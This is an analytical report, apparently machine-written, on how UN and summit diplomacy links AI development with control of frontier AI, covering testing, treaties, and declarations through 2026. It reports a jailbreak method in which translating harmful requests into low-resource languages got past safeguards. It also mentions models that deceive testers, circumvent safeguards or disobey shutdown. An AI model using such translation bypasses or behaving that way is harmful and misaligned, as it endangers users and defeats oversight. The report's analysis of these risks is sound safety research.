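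Developers can compromise by offering "structured access", in which people use a powerful model over the internet but cannot freely change it. The company can then correct faults and block some misuse. This would suit the health ministry if the company guaranteed that it would withdraw the model only for agreed safety reasons. An American company cannot give that guarantee on its own while its government can override the contract, as the order on Mythos showed.

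### Which people do safety tests miss?

Developers test their safeguards mainly in English. The Panel reported that models give unsafe outputs more readily in low-resource languages, which have little machine-readable text for training. Some of these languages have tens of millions of speakers, so describing AI risk as a development problem draws attention to a serious gap in ordinary safety work.

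Two older studies show how much weaker a model's safeguards can be in low-resource languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated dangerous English requests into such languages, raising the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when nobody was trying to trick the model. An ordinary user asking for advice in a low-resource language could therefore get less protection than an English speaker.

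Companies have replaced most of the models in those experiments, but newer research suggests that the weakness remains. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the internal pattern that appears when a model refuses a harmful request in English, then looked for the same pattern when the request was in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. For most combinations of language and model, less than 10% of the English signal remained. The models seemed to represent the meaning of the requests well enough, but this did not set off the refusal.

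This evidence describes what happens inside a model, and a weak refusal signal does not prove that a particular answer will be harmful. Four languages are also a small sample. But *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, also found across many studies that safety generally weakens as the amount of text available in a language falls.

Adding more languages to a safety filter may not be enough. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that one filter covers 119 languages, but that developers rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data to build multilingual filters. Machine translation can be poor in the languages that need the most help, as the dangerous medical errors in Tigrinya showed. The English data may also lack examples of local forms of abuse.

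The gap affects people far from where these languages are spoken, since an attacker in any country can use a translation program. It should also interest people who worry about misalignment. A model that refuses to help with a crime in English but agrees in Hausa has learned something narrower than its developers intended, and testing only in English would give them false confidence. A deceptive model would create a similar problem by behaving well in tests and differently elsewhere, though the cause would be different. Testers can find a language gap by asking questions in Hausa, but a system that recognises tests might pass in every language.

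The national testing institutes that the Panel suggested could work on both problems. Local staff would know which languages, scams and medical terms to test. International networks would benefit from more testers who do not depend on the same few companies.

Whether a new institute helps with control depends on its instructions and powers. If its founders ask only for tests of translation and bias, its staff may never check whether an agent disobeys a shutdown order. If the staff can examine a model only after release, they can warn people about an open-weight system but cannot stop it from spreading. Training programmes supply people and equipment, but access before release has to come from the developer or from a government that can compel the developer. For most leading models, that government is the United States or China.

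### Would access buy restraint?

Legitimacy is one practical reason to combine safety with development. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. According to work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Similarly, countries will probably see an AI agreement as unfair if it makes one country's lead permanent.

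Poorer countries also need a reason to accept obligations that could hold back their own AI industries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) identifies shared AI resources as one way to attract states that are not at the forefront of AI. Dennis and colleagues discussed a "Grand Bargain" in which countries would get access to AI's benefits if they joined efforts to reduce its risks. Unlike a general promise of trustworthy AI, this would give the G77 something concrete in return for supporting safety rules.

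The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual model. Most of its members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also cites the IAEA's mix of inspections and technical help. The UN's Advisory Body considered the same exchange for AI in 2024.

Proposals for international agreements on AI differ in which countries would have to make concessions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would restrict other countries' access to the most advanced chips. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) proposed an "NPT+", which would limit the spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use and share its benefits. They thought it was too early to say whether the NPT+, a system based on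 verification or an international monopoly on the technology would be most feasible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, including the countries that lead in AI.

That last condition is essential to preventing loss of control. Many countries that joined the NPT could eventually have built a bomb, so their promise not to was valuable, but most developing countries could not train a frontier model in the near future, so a similar promise from them would change little. The United States, China and their companies, which would also provide the access, are the ones whose restraint matters. If an agreement restrained only the recipients, poorer countries would accept inspections while the most dangerous work continued elsewhere.

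Poorer countries could still contribute by reporting incidents, applying common standards to the AI products they buy, and refusing to host data centres for developers trying to avoid the rules. Such refusals would become more valuable as more countries acquire large data centres.

The nuclear comparison also fails on technical grounds. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use it and found that their authors often share the Advisory Body's doubt that inspectors could control AI as they control nuclear material. They add that private companies lead the research and that AI develops faster than institutions do. Published model weights have no direct nuclear equivalent. Advanced chips are easier to track than software, but they emit no radiation to help inspectors locate them. Baker, one of these authors, was more optimistic, arguing that verification could become manageable if governments prepared for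 it and concentrated on hardware.

Politics may be a greater obstacle. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also covers, the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Governments have no comparable shared view of AI. Critics of the nuclear regime say it created a club of privileged states, and an AI agreement run by today's leading countries could do the same. The G77 would then have good reason to regard safety as another barrier to development.

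The Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes its success to clear scientific consensus, available alternatives, and funding and technology arrangements that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to put the most advanced AI research in one international body, cites the treaty's universal ratification and the switch from chemicals called CFCs to safer HFCs.

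*The AI Risk Spectrum* acknowledges that AI moves faster than ozone-depleting chemicals did, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition. The comparison is weakest on alternatives. Refrigerator manufacturers could change chemicals and go on selling refrigerators, whereas no safer product would give an AI company or an army everything it hopes to get from the most capable systems. Even a good substitute can do harm. HFCs spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down too.

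For many development aims, though, AI tools built for a single task can already partly substitute for frontier AI. The Panel found that such tools were producing measurable gains in health, education and farming, and that they are easier to govern where mistakes are dangerous. A program that detects eye disease, for example, does not need to write code or manage other agents. Developing countries might therefore lose less from limits on frontier AI than their diplomats fear, but they would still lose something, because general-purpose models can do many jobs for which nobody has built a specialised tool, especially in small markets.

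Any bargain also depends on whether the richer side keeps its promises. Dennis and colleagues noted that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. They warned that a country that plans around promised AI resources could end up more dependent than before if the supplier withdraws them, and that powerful states could use access to force unrelated concessions. Wiaterek and Snoeij argued in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. A bargain would be more credible if an international body, rather than the supplier, decided whether a recipient had broken the rules.

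Sharing can also weaken restraint by narrowing the gap between competitors. A country that had given up on catching the leader may decide to join the race, and developers under more pressure may shorten their safety tests. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommended starting with help that carries little of this risk, such as digital infrastructure and AI applications for the Sustainable Development Goals.

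### Which remedies conflict?

| Remedy | Effect on development | Effect on control | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing in neglected languages | Safer services for more people | Closes a gap that attackers can use | Reinforce each other |
| National testing institutes | Countries can judge foreign products | More independent checks, if testers get early access | Reinforce each other on that condition |
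| Electricity, internet access and training | Large gains, with or without AI | Little direct effect | Compatible |
| Single-task tools for clinics and farms | Measurable gains where local services exist | Usually little added risk | Compatible |
| Time on cloud computers | More local research, but continued dependence | The provider can monitor and stop the work | Compatible if the provider does so |
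| Limits on training the largest models | Possible delay to some benefits | Direct restraint on the main source of danger | Partial conflict |
| Broad limits on chip exports | Fewer resources for local developers | May slow the spread of dangerous systems | Conflict |
| Publishing the most capable models' weights | Lasting access for anyone with suitable computers | No recall if a danger appears | Conflict |

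The conflicts are narrower than they appear in diplomatic debate. They are mainly over highly capable models that anyone can copy, and over broad restrictions such as limits on chip exports. Most of what the G77 asks for, including training, finance and infrastructure, does not make loss of control noticeably more likely. People who fear loss of control have no good reason to oppose these requests, and have good reason to support those that create more competent testers.

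When a text describes AI risk only as a development problem, the most serious loss is that a government can carry out every proposed remedy in good faith and leave the main source of the danger untouched. These remedies can be compatible with control of AI systems without doing much to improve it. Governments could connect every school to the internet, fund a hundred local AI projects and test models in every major African language while a few companies went on building systems that they could not reliably stop.

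Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that mid-sized economies form a partnership and pool their computers, energy, data and researchers to build frontier models. This could address both dependence and control. Members would have guaranteed access and a say in training and safety, which buyers of foreign models lack. The idea is more realistic for Europe than for most of the G77, though even Europe has only about a tenth of the computing power of the United States. Techniques for training one model across several countries are improving, but nobody has demonstrated the newest of them at the scale of the largest models. The partnership would also add a frontier developer to the race. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that it would not favour safety by default, so its members would have to agree in advance on when to slow down or stop.

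## Does attention to catastrophic risk draw attention away from present harms?

Training, finance and better internet connections rarely conflict with keeping AI systems under control, but governments must still decide how much time and money each gets. Critics of the loss-of-control account argue that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from biased software, working conditions and women's rights. The opposite worry is that talk of development draws attention away from catastrophic risk. Experiments provide fairly good evidence against the first effect among the public, but there is little evidence about either effect in governments and UN bodies.

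### Who makes each claim?

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the *Washington Post* quoted similar critics a week later. Some of them said claims about existential risk sounded "closer to a religion than research".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports that other critics, including Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, say a focus on speculative dangers suits technology companies. A company can discuss a hypothetical future machine without changing the products it sells today.

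A committee of Britain's House of Lords took the milder view that fears of extinction were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites the committee but goes further, arguing that rich countries' concern with existential risk encourages investment at poorer countries' expense, "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

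The distraction argument relies on several causal steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses separately. For example, talk of existential risk has to increase hype and investment, and the hype then has to draw attention away from present harms. But the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it probably increased fears of catastrophe too. The paper accepts that technology executives who lobby for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but they could do so without mentioning extinction.

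The reverse claim is usually implicit. When Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argued that access to a model does not make it safe, they implied that a policy on access alone neglects something important, but they did not say that one subject had drawn attention away from the other. The best argument for the reverse claim is that UN meetings have limited time. Delegates had two days in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue, whose founding purpose was development, so any time they spent discussing training courses left less for discussing control.

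### What did the experiments find?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. Through Prolific, a company that supplies participants for online studies, they recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

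Three groups each read five news headlines with a short opening text. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate harms and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, with a P value in brackets. The P value is roughly the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these values because they had run many tests.

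| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
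| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms, and in the first study they increased it. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in the third study rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

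One result favours the critics. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study was larger and found no such drop, but it was not an exact repeat because it had no British participants.

The paper's title is stronger than its results support. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, which does not prove that there is none. They also acknowledged that the capability question in the first study may have mixed up likelihood and impact. Participants read only five headlines, whereas critics are mostly concerned about the cumulative effect of following the news for years. Hoes was cautious herself, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the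 expense of alertness to present ones.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments. In the closest later work, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages make people want to act. It used a sample of 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Messages about extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation. The study did not test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, but its results make it less likely that worry about extinction is displacing worry about jobs among the public. They also give people who fear catastrophe a practical reason to talk about present harms.

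*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether distraction affects institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in taking the result as proof that the distraction claim is false. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

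### Why might diplomats be different?

A survey participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, even if their government has too few diplomats to work on both at once. Suppose a small island state has three diplomats in New York, and one of them covers both women's rights and technology. If the Security Council meets on frontier AI during a negotiation on violence against women, that diplomat must miss one, however much the government cares about both.

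Limited funding can force the same choice. Governments told the Secretary-General to staff the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", so officials who work on them have less time for other work. This is probably the most concrete way AI could crowd out other UN work. But all AI governance work, including capacity-building, takes up this time, not just work prompted by the fear of losing control.

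Concern about catastrophic risk can also increase the total attention given to AI. An alarming incident may persuade a government to hire its first AI specialist, who can then also work on present harms such as biased software. Survey data cannot show whether this effect is larger than the diversion of attention away from present harms.

### Did superintelligence displace women's rights in 2026?

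The best-known recent example of the first claim concerns the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. In *Strategic Blindness at UNGA 81*, an opinion article for Inter Press Service, Mohamed (2026) argued that superintelligence and "killer robots" had dominated attention while women's rights were given lower priority. Guterres had raised both AI and women's rights in his opening speech, warning that women's rights were "being rolled back". In Mohamed's account, the political response to the two subjects differed markedly, and the opening speeches focused heavily on technology.

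Mohamed was right that women's rights received little attention. In the Center on International Cooperation's *UNGA81* (2026), Natalie Briggs and Laura Powers described gender equality as relatively marginal in leaders' speeches. Women made up 14% of the speakers, up from 12% in 2025. Gender also received little attention in the Assembly's committees. Few statements in a debate on poverty mentioned it, although "Women in Development" was part of the agenda item. 75 countries supported a joint statement on gender and disarmament, down from 92 the year before.

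Distraction is unlikely to explain the fall from 92 to 75, because adding a country's name to a joint statement takes very little time. Briggs and Powers connected the neglect to a trend they had seen earlier in the year at the UN's Commission on the Status of Women, where governments were increasingly defending old agreements against attempts to weaken them.

Other sources also point to organised opposition. A year before the dispute, Equality Now's *The Paradox of progress and pushback* (2025) reported that well-organised movements were rolling back protections in the name of "tradition" and "sovereignty". UN Women Australia's preview of the Assembly, *UN Women at the 81st session of the UN General Assembly* (2026), also described an "organised backlash". In November, according to ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026), civil-society groups were urging governments to vote down an amendment that would add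 a sovereignty opt-out to a resolution on violence against women. A government that proposes such an amendment is already paying close attention to women's rights, so inattention does not explain its opposition.

Funding was also short, for reasons unrelated to AI. Global Issues' *Empower Her, Empower Us* (2025) described chronic underfunding and a shrinking mandate at UN Women, the UN's gender equality agency. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Justice for Women and Girls*, the United States has since stopped funding UN Women and the UN's population fund, and has paid only about $160 million of the nearly $4 billion it owes in UN dues. The UN is now considering merging the two agencies.

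It is also doubtful that superintelligence in particular dominated the opening day. In *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*, Moyo (2026) reported that Guterres saw the main threat as a lack of accountability and oversight, not the technology itself, and complained of highly concentrated power. Mohamed cites French President Emmanuel Macron as an example of the focus on technology, but Macron devoted much of his speech to wars and international law, according to *Choose international order over 'law of the jungle', urges Macron* (Global Issues, 2026).

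Some advocates for women treated AI as part of their cause. Lejava, Tuohey and Hart (2026), in *5 Takeaways from UNGA 81*, pointed out that women make up 22% of the AI workforce and less than 14% of its senior leaders, and argued that women should help write the rules for AI in peace and security. A speech on AI can therefore also address women's rights, and a simple count of topics would miss this overlap.

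### What do counts of UN texts reveal?

For *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the UN Digital Library for discussion of existential risks and found 97 mentions. Of these, 67 concerned nuclear war and only 30 concerned all other risks, including AI, engineered organisms and supervolcanoes. Boyd and Wilson called this attention inadequate and urged governments to take up the other threats at the UN.

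Boyd and Wilson's count is good evidence of neglect before ChatGPT, but it doesn't show the cause. They did not blame development language, and in 2020 few diplomats had reason to think about AI catastrophe.

The first claim looks implausible for 2023, because AI took up too little of that year's General Assembly debate to displace much else. AI came up in 39 speeches and digital development in 44, according to Digital Watch (2023). All digital subjects together made up 2.51% of the text. UN Geneva's *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* (2023) found that the speeches focused most on climate, development and peace. Far more delegations raised AI in 2026, so these figures are now a poor guide to its share of the debate.

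The drafting history offers some evidence, mostly against the reverse claim that development language pushed out catastrophic risk. If it had, the development wording should have arrived before the safety wording disappeared, or at the same time. In both UNESCO's recommendation and resolution 79/325, it arrived months later. The Global Digital Compact lost specific commitments on both subjects, which looks more like a general reluctance to make commitments than competition between the two.

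News coverage is a better example of development concerns displacing concerns about control. In *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*, Karim (2026), also writing for Inter Press Service, reported on the Geneva meeting and the Panel's report without mentioning the finding on control. The danger Karim identified in inadequate guardrails was that "entire communities risk falling behind".

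Present harms can be left off an agenda for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. A feminist analysis from the Geneva Graduate Institute noted that the Dialogue did not cover AI-enabled domestic surveillance. Such surveillance is harming people now, but many governments practise it and have their own reasons not to discuss it.

### What would a proper test measure?

To test whether attention to catastrophic risk displaces attention to present harms, researchers would have to measure scarce diplomatic resources, such as meeting hours, staff posts and money, as well as what diplomats say. They would need separate figures for loss of control, present harms from AI, and subjects outside AI. Otherwise they could count a speech about autonomous weapons or computing power as evidence that superintelligence had displaced another subject.

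*WHO and artificial intelligence* distinguishes "strong" accounts of AI, which include superintelligence and existential risk, from "weak" ones about particular uses. The "strong" category is too broad to isolate catastrophic risk, because it also covers any description of AI as a powerful force that needs urgent action. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) instead scores each government document's coverage of many separate risks as none, minimal or good. Researchers could score UN drafts in the same way and see whether coverage of present harms falls as coverage of catastrophic risk rises.

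General Assembly speeches are useful for studying this question because they go back decades and every country can give one. A German diplomat quoted in *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017) called them "the most sovereign thing that a country does" at the UN. But governments also use them to improve their image, so researchers would have to check the speeches against budgets and staffing.

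The hardest part is establishing that concern about catastrophe causes attention to present harms to fall. A good test needs a sudden rise in that concern that is unrelated to the politics of women's rights or development. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face may have caused such a rise. If concern about catastrophe crowds out other subjects, attention to them should then have fallen more in small missions that took up frontier AI than in large missions that could assign more staff. *What Drives the International Development Agenda?* (Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov, 2017) used speeches from 1970 to 2016 to study which features of a country influence how it talks about development. A similar analysis could help separate the effect of AI from differences between countries, including how far each has joined the backlash against women's rights.

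The UN promised a second Global Risk Report by December 2026 to track changes in how people perceive global risks, according to IISD's *Inaugural report identifies AI, frontier tech as top risks in 2025-2031*. Data on perceptions will have the same weakness as the Zurich ratings, because officials can call two risks urgent without funding work on either.

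## Which safety measures have won international backing, and did wording decide it?

Nearly every government has accepted capacity-building, scientific assessment and dialogue on AI. Far fewer have asked for mandatory tests of new models, and no group of governments has agreed to halt work on the most dangerous ones. Development language probably helped some texts attract signatures, but what each measure demands explains this pattern better. Governments readily support measures that require little of the leading AI companies and the countries where they operate, but support falls when a measure would restrain them or cost a lot of money, whether or not it is presented as a development issue.

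### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The 28 states and the EU that signed its declaration warned of unintended problems of control, but they also wrote that development-oriented policies could help poorer countries build AI capacity, so the text linked safety and development from the start. The declaration was not binding, but Britain and the United States each announced a government AI safety institute that week.

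Ministers from 27 countries and the EU backed a more technical statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. China attended but did not sign. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, the criteria for judging a frontier model could include its capabilities and "propensities", its safeguards, and the setting in which people use it. Propensities are what a model tends to do, which matters for loss of control because a model may be able to deceive its testers but never try. The ministers also planned to work out thresholds at which risks would become severe, and gave evasion of human oversight as an example. Sixteen companies made separate promises in Seoul, including not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

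Roughly 60 countries, including China, signed the statement on inclusion and sustainability at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. US Vice-President JD Vance warned at the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text was unclear on global governance and national security. India held the next summit a year later. According to Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact*, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi declaration by 21 February 2026, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91. The declaration deals with the social and economic effects of advanced AI and with capacity-building.

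The number of endorsements more than tripled between Seoul and New Delhi, as the subject moved from control towards development. The change in wording may not explain the increase, because the guest lists also changed. Britain invited only a small group to Bletchley, so most of the countries missing from its declaration were never asked to sign it. The American record does not fit the wording explanation either. The United States signed the two texts that dealt with loss of control, then refused to sign the one about inclusion. A simpler explanation is that its government had changed in between, from Joe Biden's to Donald Trump's.

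### The call for red lines and the vote on the Panel

In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, urged governments to agree on red lines for AI, meaning limits that nobody may cross. In their appeal, *red lines*, the signatories warned that meaningful human control would become harder to exert and called for an agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the companies' chief executives did not, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

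The signatories of the 2025 appeal did not list any red lines. An earlier statement, which many of them had also signed, proposed bans on systems that replicate themselves, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own or hide their abilities from testers. Leaving out the list presumably made the appeal easier to sign, much as vague wording does at the UN, but it left governments with the hardest part, deciding what to ban. They had not reached an agreement on red lines by early December 2026. Transformer had predicted this, citing mainly American opposition.

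The United States put that opposition on record in February 2026 by voting against the appointment of the Scientific Panel, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay cast the other vote against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour. The other 72 UN members did not vote, so only about three-fifths of the membership voted for the panel.

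Governments had given the Panel a non-prescriptive mandate, but Lauren Lovelace, the American representative, still called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Neutral wording did not win the support of the government with the most at stake. Lovelace objected to the UN's role and not to any phrase about catastrophe, so her response is some of the clearest evidence against the idea that wording decides support.

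### The Call for Control and its signatories

Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. The leaders who signed it addressed three groups:

- Companies should accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge its risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
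- UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Outlets have counted the signatories differently. Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) gave 22 countries, while Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gave 21 and the European Commission. The official list of 21 September has 22 names (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It covers 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The Finnish press release also gives 20 (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The statement stayed open to other leaders, so the total may have risen since.

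The signatories wrote that AI must remain under human control, and mentioned systems that had circumvented safeguards in tests. They also promised to act "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", pairing safety with development. The development half is unusually practical because it asks that countries in every region have access to "trusted evaluation", which would let governments judge models as well as use them.

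Five of the 20 countries belong to the G77: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Kenya, Singapore and the Emirates had signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, so they evidently did not need the promise on access to support a text on frontier AI. The promise is more likely to have persuaded South Africa, which had signed at neither and was pressing that same week for a greater African say in AI rules. But President Cyril Ramaphosa may have signed because of the break-ins instead.

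Personal diplomacy probably mattered too. Ten of the 20 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration in their own names. Six of the other ten are Nordic or Baltic states, including the two organisers.

Stanciuc listed the main absentees as the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. All six had signed the Bletchley declaration, which mentioned problems of control, so the vocabulary alone probably did not put them off. Absence also does not always mean opposition. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency, and France joined a separate declaration in November.

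### The Security Council and the US–China channel

France's foreign minister chaired the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI on 23 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France justified bringing the subject to the Council, which deals with peace and security, by arguing that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. That argument is about misuse, although the meeting also covered loss of control. France reframed a safety problem as a security problem, and this got the subject onto the Council's agenda.

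Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Council's members. Aguirre reported that they asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Council can adopt binding resolutions, but this briefing imposed no duties.

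Two days later the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are nearly identical except for one term. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote of "AI" throughout. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also used "AI".

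Trump uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI because he dislikes the usual one, so the title is not evidence that the two governments share a view of systems that far exceed human ability. It is better evidence about the effect of wording, since the governments agreed on the same channel even though each kept its own vocabulary.

It is unclear how much the channel will do. In the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) described a summit with no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued working groups that could keep problems from escalating. As of 17 November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without a shared threshold, each side can decide that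 an embarrassing incident of its own is not serious enough to report.

Before the leaders met again, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping urged cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a more ambitious result, but this is hard to reconcile with Trump's remarks, and the "guardrails" may be little more than the alert channel.

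Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This resembles a red line, but for now it rests on one official's account.

### The Paris declaration

The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, also signed, as did four civil-society groups, one represented by Bengio. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The framework would cover misuse and the risks of "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss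 of control".

The signatories' firmest commitments were to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also wanted methods and results to be more accessible to countries in different regions, and they opened by calling for AI that is "widely available to all". The repository could help ministries in countries without their own testing institutes.

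They were more cautious about limits. They promised to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so the promise restricts them most where the national authority is strict. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not on the 9 November list.

Six governments signed the declaration, which uses the phrase "loss of control", compared with 20 for the Call, which describes the danger without that phrase. Bahrain was the only G77 member to sign the declaration. The gap is reasonable evidence that wording mattered, but the declaration's format probably mattered more. The declaration came out of a single day's discussions with companies and asked more of its signatories, and five of the six governments had already signed the Call.

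### Twelve measures compared

The widest organised support for shared standards is outside the UN, in the G7's Hiroshima Process. By late October 2025, 57 countries and one region had joined its Friends Group, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Joining requires little, and Brookings noted that the G7's own leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted in June 2026.

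The table gives the strongest international text behind each measure, leaving out EU law. "No vote" is weaker evidence of support than a signature.

| Measure | Strongest text | States behind it | Does it bind? | Money or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building | Resolution 78/311, 2024 | No vote; over 140 sponsors | No | Training from individual states, above all China |
| Global AI fund | Global Digital Compact, 2024, which asks for financing options | No vote | No | An earlier target of 100 million dollars disappeared in the talks |
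| Scientific assessment | Resolution 79/325, 2025 | No vote; 117 to 2 on the members | It sets up the Panel but does not oblige states to act on its findings | 40 experts, with UN staff from existing budgets |
| Dialogue | Resolution 79/325 | No vote | It sets up the meetings only | A joint secretariat, also from existing budgets |
| Shared standards | Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | The G7; 57 countries in the Friends Group | No | The OECD collects companies' reports |
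| Incident reporting | US–China arrangement and the Call, both September 2026 | 2 and 20 | No | No public word on who staffs the US–China channel |
| Pre-deployment testing | The Call | 20 | No | National institutes in some countries |
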